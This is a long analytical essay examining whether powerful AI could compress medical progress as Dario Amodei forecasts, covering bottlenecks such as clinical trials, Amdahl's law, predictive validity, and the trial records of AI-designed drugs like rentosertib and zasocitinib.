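Most of the promises brought real progress, but it was smaller or later than advertised, or both. Someone who wrote off the war on cancer in 1976 would have failed to foresee the progress against myeloma and the several million lives saved. The failures that needed a discount in probability were mostly sweeping claims that a whole category, such as all deaths or a whole profession, would disappear. The claim that the cancer death rate would be halved was roughly half right, while the claim that cancer deaths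 would end fell almost entirely short, even though the same scientists were working on the same disease over much the same years.

The forecasters also predicted technical progress better than its consequences. MYCIN chose antibiotics as well as specialists did. The genome project delivered its sequence early, and software learned to read scans in about the time Hinton predicted. In each case, the expected consequences took far longer or turned out differently, because they depended on hospitals, on bodies more complicated than the forecaster had assumed, or on demand that nobody had foreseen. AlphaFold's success in predicting protein shapes may be another early technical result of this kind, and the companies now designing drugs with AI have set their own dates.

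The sofosbuvir forecast came true, but it was made after the main uncertainties had been resolved. Scientists had identified the virus, the molecule existed, and early patients had been cured. A forecast made in 1989, when scientists had only identified the virus, would have needed to allow another 24 years. In 2026, most of the diseases on Amodei's list are closer to where hepatitis C was in 1989 than to where it was in 2011. For Alzheimer's and most mental illness, scientists have yet to agree on the underlying cause.

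## Which parts of medical research more intelligence could speed up

Researchers took 24 years to get from discovering the hepatitis C virus to a cure, spending part of that time working out what to do and part waiting for results. Amodei's promise depends on how much of medical research time goes to each. If medicine is mostly short of good ideas, millions of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners could greatly shorten the process. They could do much less about the time it takes for cells to divide, patients to enrol and diseases to run their course.

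### The case for a tenfold speed-up

Economists ask how much extra output a little more labour, land or machinery brings while the others stay fixed. An air force with plenty of pilots and too few planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, task by task.

Many biologists would expect AI to speed up medical research only a little, because they think of it as a way to analyse data and know how poor their data often are. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing new methods.

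His argument that this would transform the field starts from the claim that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a treatment that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from such tools.

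Amodei argues that a shortage of talent limits how often these discoveries appear. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Many successful projects also began small, with few people believing in them, so their success did not depend on huge budgets. And because most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei concludes that enough brilliant researchers could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

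He does not think research could speed up a hundredfold in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The two views are consistent if researchers can run an almost unlimited number of projects in parallel but can shorten each one only so far.

Amodei offers no count of discoveries to support his figures of one a year and half of all progress, so they are an experienced biologist's impression. The other evidence is open to more than one reading. The same few people may make many discoveries partly because funders give money and equipment to those who have already succeeded. CRISPR's 25 years were partly spent gathering data. Japanese researchers noticed repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA in 1987. Other biologists then had to sequence many bacteria and viruses before it became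 clear, in 2005, that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Laboratories spent several more years working out how bacteria use those stretches to cut an invader's genes. Better thinkers would have saved some of this time, but they would still have needed the sequencing and the laboratory work.

Turning a research tool into a treatment takes longer than Amodei's essay implies. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA. Doctors treated the first sickle cell patient with it in 2019, and American regulators approved the treatment in 2023, 11 years after the tool appeared. That is longer than the 5 to 10 years Amodei gives for his entire "compressed century" of progress.

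### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei lists five things that could limit even a very intelligent system. He expects them to limit it severely at first, then less as AI finds ways around them.

| Limit | How it slows medical research | Ways round it that Amodei suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones | Learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
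| Need for data | Measurements are plentiful but noisy, and few of them isolate one effect from thousands of others | Building better instruments |
| Complexity | The body's chemistry is so tangled that changing one part predictably is hard | Tools that act precisely on one part, though some systems will stay unpredictable |
| Human constraints | Laws on trials, bureaucracy, and people's reluctance to change their habits | Improving the trial system, or creating places where trials involve less bureaucracy |
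| Physical law | Some changes are irreversible, as with a stirred pudding | None |

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the biology writer Niko McCarty gives examples of how tight these limits are today. Human cells divide about once a day. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. The only reliable way to find out whether a common bacterium will make a working protein from a plant's gene is to try it. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that failed for six months because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. A very intelligent system would also have struggled if it couldn't see the oily film in the dish.

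McCarty's examples also show that some apparently fixed speeds can change. The bacterium that most laboratories use doubles every 20 minutes at best, but one from a salt marsh in Georgia doubles in 9.4 minutes. He argues that researchers need faster experiments and better measurements before AI models of the cell can replace much laboratory work. He thinks AI and laboratory methods have to improve together, so better reasoning alone cannot make up for the shortage of data.

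Other readers thought Amodei was wrong about where the limits lie. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum thread about the essay, saw no reason to be confident that systems far smarter than people would fail to get around most of the bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to calling any of them permanent, but to meet the promised deadline, AI would have to find workarounds, build them and persuade people to use them within 5 to 10 years. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a review on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, put more weight on human failings and on legal and institutional constraints, which laboratory progress does least to ease.

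### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out in 1967 how much a faster component can speed up a whole computer. His rule applies to any job whose steps follow one another. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes on the steps you improve, and *s* how many times faster those steps become. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

As *s* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the gain approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) but never exceeds it. The time spent on the unimproved steps therefore limits the gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies the same formula to AI agents and treats the parts of a task that need fresh human thought as the steps that do not speed up.

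If developing a drug takes ten years, six of them in human trials, and AI makes the other four years' work a hundred times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks. The whole project still takes about six years, which is about 1.7 times as fast, and making the early work a million times faster would add almost nothing. The gain is smaller when AI speeds up a smaller share of the project. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a research project, in which case making them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the total time.

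By the figures Narasimhan of Novartis gives, developing a drug takes 12 years, four of them before the first human dose. Eliminating those four years would make drugs arrive only 1.5 times as fast. To make the process ten times as fast, companies would have to fit everything, including all three phases of trials and the regulator's review, into about 14 months. More talent alone may be enough for a tenfold rise in discoveries, as Amodei says, but getting drugs to patients ten times as fast also requires much shorter trials.

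The law applies only if improving one step doesn't affect the others. AI might break this condition by designing drugs so good that they take less time to test, and Amodei relies on this possibility.

### More drugs, but not sooner

Engineers call the time one item takes from start to finish its latency, and the number of items finished per year the throughput. Parallel work raises throughput but doesn't shorten latency. A distillery that fills ten times as many barrels will eventually sell ten times as much twelve-year-old whisky, but the first bottle will still take twelve years. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson used this distinction to offer a hopeful counterpart to Amdahl's law, pointing out that people with more processors usually tackle bigger problems in the same time instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

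Amodei's tenfold claim is about throughput. Suppose powerful AI arrived tomorrow and designed excellent drugs within a month, but trials and review still took the eight years Narasimhan allows for them. For those eight years, patients would receive only drugs already in development today. New drugs would then arrive in large numbers. The tenfold gain would be obvious over thirty years, but it wouldn't show at all in the first five. Latency, the delay before the first new drugs arrive, matters most for a promise with a deadline of 5 to 10 years.

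Parallel work helps in one way before the deadline. If a company tests 30 drugs for the same disease at once, each with Narasimhan's 8% chance of approval, the probability that at least one succeeds is 92%, provided their chances are independent. But if all 30 rest on the same mistaken idea about the disease, they will probably fail together, and researchers will have to learn from the failure and start again. Amodei allows for "a few tries", and at one year each, three fit comfortably into his window. But if it takes four years to find out that a try has failed and eight years to complete a successful one, even success on the second try comes after twelve years.

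Testing ten times as many drugs would also take ten times as many patients, unless each trial shrank. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise this problem in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They expect the cost of producing a new hypothesis to fall almost to zero while the cost of testing one stays high, and write that without big changes, automated ideas will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". Trial volunteers are scarce, and treatments that AI tailors to small groups of patients could make them scarcer by dividing people with one disease into many narrow categories. The researchers' caution counts for more than the same remark from a drug maker because they work for a company that sells AI.

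Tomašev and colleagues also consider two ways to avoid testing on people. AI could search existing medical records, but these show which things occur together, not which causes which. It could also run simulations, but these are crude copies of real bodies, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that work only in the simulation. They recommend using both methods to discard bad ideas before the real experiments begin.

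Their worry has some historical support. They cite Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards), the finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Over the same decades, computing became vastly cheaper and chemists learned to screen compounds far faster. Powerful AI would be a much larger change than either, but so far cheaper early-stage work has not made drugs cheaper to develop.

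### Nine research tasks and eight doubtful researchers

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much AI could speed up biomedical research. They divided a research project into nine tasks. Eight are mostly mental: reviewing existing knowledge, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethical approval, analysing data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and publishing it. Only the experiment itself is physical. They then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications.

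The reports fell into two groups. Some showed modest gains, such as a robotic system that made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Others showed much larger ones, such as a program that wrote encyclopaedia-style articles on scientific topics in 8 minutes, which human editors said took them 10 to 40 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the first group to estimate that current AI could make both physical and mental tasks about twice as fast. They used the second to estimate that future AI could speed up physical tasks by as much as 25 times and mental tasks by as much as 100 times.

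They applied these figures to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of waiting for biological processes that nothing could speed up.

| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mental work as now** | 36 months | 31.5 months | 27.4 months |
| **Mental work 2 times faster** | 24 months | 19.5 months | 15.4 months |
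| **Mental work 100 times faster** | 12.2 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |

The bottom right-hand corner shows a tenfold gain, the same as Amodei's, and the three fixed months make up more than 80% of the time that remains. The result depends heavily on the assumption that only three months are fixed. If all 12 laboratory months were waiting time, the project would still take a year and the gain would be about three times. The project in the example also ends with a published paper, long before any drug reaches a patient. The researchers acknowledge that work on whole animals would speed up less than work in dishes or on computers.

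The large figures are also unreliable for forecasting. Most come from narrow tasks under favourable conditions, and people rarely publish results that show no speed-up. As Hebenstreit and colleagues note, designing an antibody fragment quickly does not mean finishing a project quickly, because somebody still has to check that the design works. They do not count the possibility that AI replaces some experiments, which could shorten even the fixed months.

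They put their estimates to eight senior biomedical researchers who had led projects published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. These projects had taken six years on average, twice as long as the invented one, with about 73% of the time going on mental work. Most of the eight thought the top figures too high for the central scientific tasks:

- All seven who answered said so about designing experiments.
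- Seven of eight said so about carrying experiments out.
- Seven of eight said so about forming hypotheses.

They were more willing to believe in large gains for paperwork. Four of seven found the estimate plausible for ethical approval, and four of eight found it plausible for writing papers.

The surveyed scientists' doubts weaken Amodei's case less than they seem to. The survey asked about a hundredfold gain in mental work, and someone could reject that but accept a tenfold gain. Eight people are also a small sample, and scientists may overrate how hard their own best work is to replace. Still, nearly as many of them doubted the hundredfold figure for forming hypotheses as for any other task, and Amodei expects AI to contribute most through new ideas.

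When asked what else would slow research down, all eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. One said that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time". Others mentioned the cost of automated equipment and the difficulty of connecting one machine to another. Hebenstreit and colleagues add institutional delays. Ethical approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. One study found that peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before publication, took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on it. AI could in principle remove the waiting, which made up nearly all of those 17 weeks, but only if journals and scientists agreed.

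### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei responds to the objection that clinical trials limit the pace of medical research. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to show a real benefit. A drug with a large effect would need far fewer patients, and regulators have faster approval routes for such drugs. He estimates that one could take about a year from start to finish.

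The statistics support his point about the number of patients. Suppose that half of the people with some cancer die within two years, and a new drug lowers that to 45%. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs nearly 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug lowers the death rate to 10%, about 20 in each group are enough. Researchers could find 40 patients much faster than 3,200, but they would still have to wait up to two years to see who survives.

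The hepatitis C pill sofosbuvir comes close to Amodei's ideal because it has a large effect that a quick blood test can measure. It still took about two years to go from the start of Phase 3 to approval.

Amodei's example is the Covid-19 vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. Nine months is roughly the time from the first volunteer's injection in March 2020 to emergency authorisation in the United States that December. Full approval came in August 2021 for Pfizer's vaccine and in January 2022 for Moderna's.

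Design took up little of the time needed to develop Moderna's Covid vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design within about two days. Authorisation came roughly eleven months after the sequence was published, so an AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days.

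The trial was quick because of several conditions that AI does not supply. The American government committed more than $10 billion to Covid vaccines, so manufacturers could run stages side by side and make doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Volunteers were plentiful, and hospitals suspended many other trials. Most importantly, the virus was spreading widely, so infections accumulated fast. Of the roughly 30,000 people in Moderna's trial, 196 fell ill with Covid, 185 of them in the placebo group. The vaccine was about 94% effective, a very large effect compared with most drugs. The trial still had to be very large because only about one in 80 unvaccinated volunteers fell ill with Covid in a few months.

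Much of the science was also ready beforehand. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that the body would not attack it. Researchers working on MERS, a related virus, had learned to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Counting from 2005, the vaccines took 15 years. Amodei cites mRNA vaccines as an example of work that was delayed by lack of support, and he may be right that some of those years were avoidable.

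His two-month figure looks too low even for an emergency. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a typical volunteer to have been monitored for safety for two months after the second. Approval in two months would have required skipping most of that monitoring and relying on antibody levels or on deliberately infecting volunteers. Some people argued for such steps in 2020, but the dispute was about how much risk to accept, and a better-designed vaccine would not have settled it.

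The Covid vaccines are good evidence that people can remove years of delay when they want to badly enough. They are weaker evidence that AI can do so, and governments could hardly make the same effort for hundreds of diseases at once.

Amodei has since repeated the one-year estimate in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, answers in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei conflates a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs in rats without ovaries, whose bones thin much as women's do after the menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs in Phase 3 succeed, against 57.8% for all diseases. If a high chance of success were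 enough to make trials quick, osteoporosis trials should be among the quickest.

Fracture trials of osteoporosis drugs typically involve 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so researchers have to follow many people until enough fractures occur. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. A much more powerful drug would need fewer participants, which supports Amodei's argument, but fractures would not happen any sooner.

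How long a trial takes therefore depends partly on the disease. Doctors can often tell within weeks whether a drug has cleared an infection, but showing that a drug prevents Alzheimer's means treating healthy people and waiting, perhaps for many years, to see who becomes ill. Teslo expects companies with better AI to favour diseases that give quick answers, and cites a 2015 study that found such a pattern in cancer research. The FDA usually accepts early signs of benefit for blood cancers but only about half the time for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending.

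### Trials are getting longer

Trials have not become shorter during the recent AI boom. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, tracks the median time from the start of Phase 1 to approval. It was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, matching the 2022 peak, according to an IQVIA executive in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The median time to enrol a trial's patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months in 2025.

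One bad year is weak evidence of a trend. A year earlier, IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) had put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years. That figure has since been revised by more than a third of the rise now reported for 2025. The mix of trials has also changed. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), cancer trials enrolled patients faster, but they are slow trials and made up a larger share of the total. Most important, a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of trials started them in about 2015, so today's AI had little chance to affect most of that time. The figures contradict the claim that AI has already made drug development faster, but they are little guide to what powerful AI would do.

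Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that AI's benefit so far has shown up in the success rates of some small companies' drugs, not in the industry's overall speed.

The same figures suggest that time could be saved in recruiting patients and in the gaps between trials. If a drug goes through three trials and each takes 16.3 months to enrol, enrolment takes about four of the ten years. The gaps, when companies analyse results, make decisions and prepare for the next phase, take about another 20 months. These sums are rough because the medians come from different sets of drugs, but they imply that recruitment and administration take more than half of the ten years. If companies eliminated the gaps and halved the enrolment time, ten years would become a little over six. A drug that AI designed in a few months could then reach patients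 within Amodei's window, though with little time for a second attempt.

Companies and regulators are trying to speed up clinical trials, but their efforts have not yet shortened the median time. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes two companies, Vial and Formation Bio, that hope to cut the time and cost of trials with better technology. IQVIA sells AI tools for finding patients and for preparing the next trial while the current one is still running. The FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Japan's drug regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer. Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026 Looks at the Science, Setbacks and Systems* (2026) reports that regulators acted this year to speed up the review of trials and allow more flexible study methods.

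Teslo thinks changing the rules would speed up trials more than technology would. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator, while American companies usually need clearance from both an ethics board and the FDA. People in the industry have told her that Australian trials start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. Quicker early trials would also give AI developers more of the human data their models lack.

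Her other proposal is to let companies prove a drug's value with surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict a later benefit. For osteoporosis, regulators could accept denser bones as evidence that fewer will break. This would remove waiting time that recruiting more patients cannot, and AI might help find good surrogates by comparing the results of many past trials. But someone first has to gather data held by rival companies and persuade a regulator that the measurement predicts the outcome. For bone density, that took 12 years.

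## How AI-designed drugs have done in human trials

Amodei expects trials to get quicker because AI will design drugs that work much better than today's. Companies have already tested more than a hundred drugs developed with AI's help in people, so it is possible to check whether the early ones work better. Because the companies used tools far weaker than the powerful AI he describes, the results are better evidence of where AI helps than of how much it might help later.

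### Two ways to fail

A drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological idea behind it is wrong, as Santoro (2026) explains in an essay on investment in AI drug companies. A wrong molecule might break down too fast, miss its target or damage other organs. If the idea is wrong, the molecule can work as designed and still not help patients, because its target does not drive the disease.

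Problems with a drug molecule tend to show up in Phase 1, though some side effects appear only in larger or longer trials. A wrong choice of target tends to show up in Phase 2, when researchers first find out whether blocking the target helps patients.

AI has helped more with designing molecules than with understanding disease. How tightly a compound binds to a protein depends on chemistry and physics, where the rules are known and researchers have many measurements for training models. Data on the causes of disease are sparse and noisy. Santoro overstates AI's success with molecules in concluding that it has "largely conquered" failures of the molecule while barely touching failures to understand the disease. In August 2025 Schrödinger, a company whose software simulates how molecules bind, stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients in Phase 1 died from the treatment, according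 to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

### Why better tests beat more compounds

Long before Phase 1, researchers choose one drug from thousands of candidates by testing them in cells, animals or computer models. A test's predictive validity is how well it forecasts results in patients. Rats without ovaries, which stand in for women with osteoporosis, have high predictive validity. Many drugs that helped mice engineered to develop the brain plaques of Alzheimer's did nothing for people, so those mice have low predictive validity.

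Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, compared the value of better tests with that of testing more compounds. They measured a test's predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Raising the correlation by 0.1, a change many people in the industry would consider small or impossible to measure, could matter as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many compounds.

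A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a company tests many compounds and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and real effects both follow the familiar bell curve, then on average

quality of the chosen compound = predictive validity × highest score.

Quality and score are both measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The highest score among 1,000 compounds is typically about 3.24. Among 10,000 it is only about 3.85, because very high scores are rare. A company that tests 10,000 compounds with a predictive validity of 0.5 can expect a drug of quality 1.93 (0.5 × 3.85). One that tests 1,000 with a predictive validity of 0.6 can expect 1.94 (0.6 × 3.24), a slightly better drug with a tenth of the testing.

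This helps to explain Eroom's law, the long fall in new drugs per dollar of research. Scannell and Bosley estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. They note that drugs also became more likely to fail in trials than they had been in the 1970s. They suggest that companies found good drugs for diseases where animal tests predicted human results well, such as high blood pressure, and were left working on diseases with poor tests. Scannell had earlier also blamed stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on good old drugs that have become cheap. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, and by 2020 he and other researchers were reporting a modest recovery, which they attributed partly to better information about drug targets.

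Using AI to design ten times as many molecules adds much less than ten times the value if researchers still test them in the same mice. An AI that predicts human results slightly better than mouse tests do could add a great deal.

### Success rates so far

Jayatunga and colleagues, mostly at Boston Consulting Group, made the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished Phase 1, 21 had succeeded, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney disease research. That success rate of 87.5%, usually quoted as 80% to 90%, compares with a historical 40% to 65%. Of the ten with Phase 2 results, four had succeeded,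 roughly the rate drug companies achieve without AI.

These samples are small, so the true success rates are uncertain. By a standard statistical method, the Phase 1 result of 21 successes in 24 is consistent with a true rate between about 68% and 97%. Even 68% is slightly above the usual rate, so the Phase 1 advantage is probably real. The Phase 2 result of four successes in ten is consistent with a true rate between 12% and 74%. Ten drugs are too few to prove that AI does not help with efficacy, though people often cite the Phase 2 result as proof.

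The drugs in the count may also have been easier than average:

- Companies apply the "AI-discovered" label unevenly, and much of the data came from their own announcements, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out.
- The 75 included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. Earlier volunteers had often taken these safely.
- Bender and colleagues, whose objection *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports, note that most AI companies work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely with or without AI.

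IQVIA's 2026 comparison deals with some of this. Its researchers checked AI's part in each drug, then compared small companies' AI drugs with other drugs from companies of the same kind and size. In the latest three-year period, 75% of the AI drugs passed Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2 they did about as well as the others, which is reassuring, because more of them would have failed there if AI were merely getting weak drugs through Phase 1. Too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. However, the group was fairly small, and AI was most often used to design a molecule for a target that scientists already knew, so Bender's objection still applies.

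More Phase 2 results have been slow to come. IntuitionLabs describes a count, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, of 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered trials with AI's help. Sixty had completed Phase 1, but only eight had completed Phase 2. Researchers define AI drugs differently, so later counts can be lower. The median company had taken 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial. That is hard to reconcile with claims of discovering drugs in weeks, though part of that time went to building the company and its software.

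### What better Phase 1 results are worth

The chance that a drug entering trials will reach the market is the product of its chances at each stage. For 2011 to 2020, the American trade group BIO found that 52% of drugs passed Phase 1, 28.9% passed Phase 2, 57.8% passed Phase 3 and 90.6% of those submitted won approval. The product is 7.9%, which rounds to Narasimhan's 8%. The table changes one or two of these rates and keeps the rest.

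| Scenario | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Approved, of drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry rates, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% | 7.9% |
| Phase 1 as in IQVIA's AI group | 75% | 29% | 11.4% |
| Phase 1 as in Jayatunga's count | 87.5% | 29% | 13.2% |
| Every drug passes Phase 1 | 100% | 29% | 15.1% |
| Phase 2 success doubles | 52% | 58% | 15.7% |
| Jayatunga's Phase 1 rate and doubled Phase 2 success | 87.5% | 58% | 26.5% |

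At Jayatunga's Phase 1 success rate, a drug would be about 1.7 times as likely to be approved. Boston Consulting Group, using ranges and a higher Phase 2 rate, estimated that the chance of approval would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%, or nearly double. Improving Phase 1 alone can't raise approvals much more than that, because about half of drugs already pass it. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would increase approvals more than a perfect Phase 1 would, and doing both would more than triple them.

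The difference in cost is larger. Santoro puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2 and $20 million or often far more for Phase 3. At those prices and the usual success rates, companies spend about $175 million on trials for each approval. With Jayatunga's Phase 1 rate they would spend $154 million, a modest saving, because most of the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 fail in Phase 2. If Phase 2 success doubled instead, they would spend $107 million. More expensive Phase 3 trials would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

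Jayatunga's result of four successes in ten is only weak evidence on whether AI has doubled the Phase 2 success rate. If AI had changed nothing and the true rate were still 29%, the chance of exactly four successes in ten would be about 19%. If AI had doubled the rate to 58%, the chance would be about 13%. The result is only about 1.5 times as likely under no change as under doubling, so it should hardly change the view of anyone who already had one. IQVIA's comparison points the same way as Jayatunga's and is better designed, but its group was also small.

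Doubling Phase 2 success is ambitious but not absurd. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found in *Nature* that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market if human genetics supported their targets. Choosing better targets has therefore already produced a gain of this size, for the minority of diseases where genetics clearly identifies a target. If AI could do the same for other diseases, it would matter much more than another improvement in chemistry. Most AI companies have not tried, since they start from targets that others found.

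### Rentosertib

One exception is rentosertib, a drug from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Insilico says it went from choosing a target to a candidate ready for safety testing in about 18 months for $2.6 million. Santoro says this usually takes four to six years.

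In the Phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in those on the placebo. Existing drugs only slow the decline, so an increase would be an advance.

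About 18 patients took each dose, however, so the results were uncertain. The true average gain on the top dose could plausibly have been as small as 11 millilitres, and the placebo group's true average could have been from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years. The result was good enough to justify a larger trial, which began dosing patients in September 2026. It will follow about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year of treatment, with main results expected in October 2029.

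Phase 1 began in early 2022, so rentosertib will have spent more than seven years in trials by then. AI may have saved about three years before the trials, but there is little sign that it has saved time since. If rentosertib succeeds, though, it would be the first AI-designed drug to show that AI can choose a new target that matters in patients. At BIO's success rate for Phase 3 drugs of all kinds, its chance of succeeding is somewhat better than even.

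### Zasocitinib and the label "AI-designed"

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion up front. The drug blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive inflammation.

Takeda tested it in two Phase 3 trials, of 693 and 1,108 patients. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) gives the shares of patients whose skin was clear or almost clear after 16 weeks:

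| Treatment | First trial (693 patients) | Second trial (1,108 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| Apremilast, an older pill | 32.1% | 29.7% |
| Placebo | 10.7% | 12.6% |

These are large effects in large trials, and much firmer evidence than there is for rentosertib. Takeda also tested zasocitinib head-to-head against Sotyktu, an approved Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA has agreed to a faster review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

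If zasocitinib is approved, headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug, but that label is open to dispute. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 after screening more than 13,000 with a combination of machine learning and simulations that calculate the physical forces between a molecule and its target. Chemists have used such simulations for decades, and few people called them AI. Nimbus's own head of research, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that he would not call zasocitinib the first AI-approved drug. In Dermatology Times, however, three dermatology experts agreed that AI's role in zasocitinib marked a shift in how drugs for complex diseases can be designed.

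The FDA does not record whether a company used AI, so it cannot settle whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug. The label matters less than what the computers contributed. They helped Nimbus find a more precise molecule, and the comparison with Sotyktu suggests that the precision helped patients a lot. But the target was already known, since Sotyktu's approval in 2022 had shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computation improves drugs for known targets, but no evidence that it can find a treatment where medicine lacks one.

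### Drugs that were safe but did not work

Recursion, a company in Utah, uses robots and image-reading software to see how compounds change the appearance of cells. It used this method to choose REC-994, an older compound, for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which tangles of blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. In Phase 2, the tangles shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. The effect did not last, and Recursion dropped the drug along with two others in May 2025.

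Verge Genomics, a Californian company, used AI to search for drug targets in data from human tissue, which ought to predict results in patients better than data from mice. The search led to VRG50635, a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control movement. In an early trial in patients, the drug missed its main goal for efficacy. Blood levels of a protein that damaged nerves release rose when they should have fallen. Verge has since turned from developing its own drugs to working with partners.

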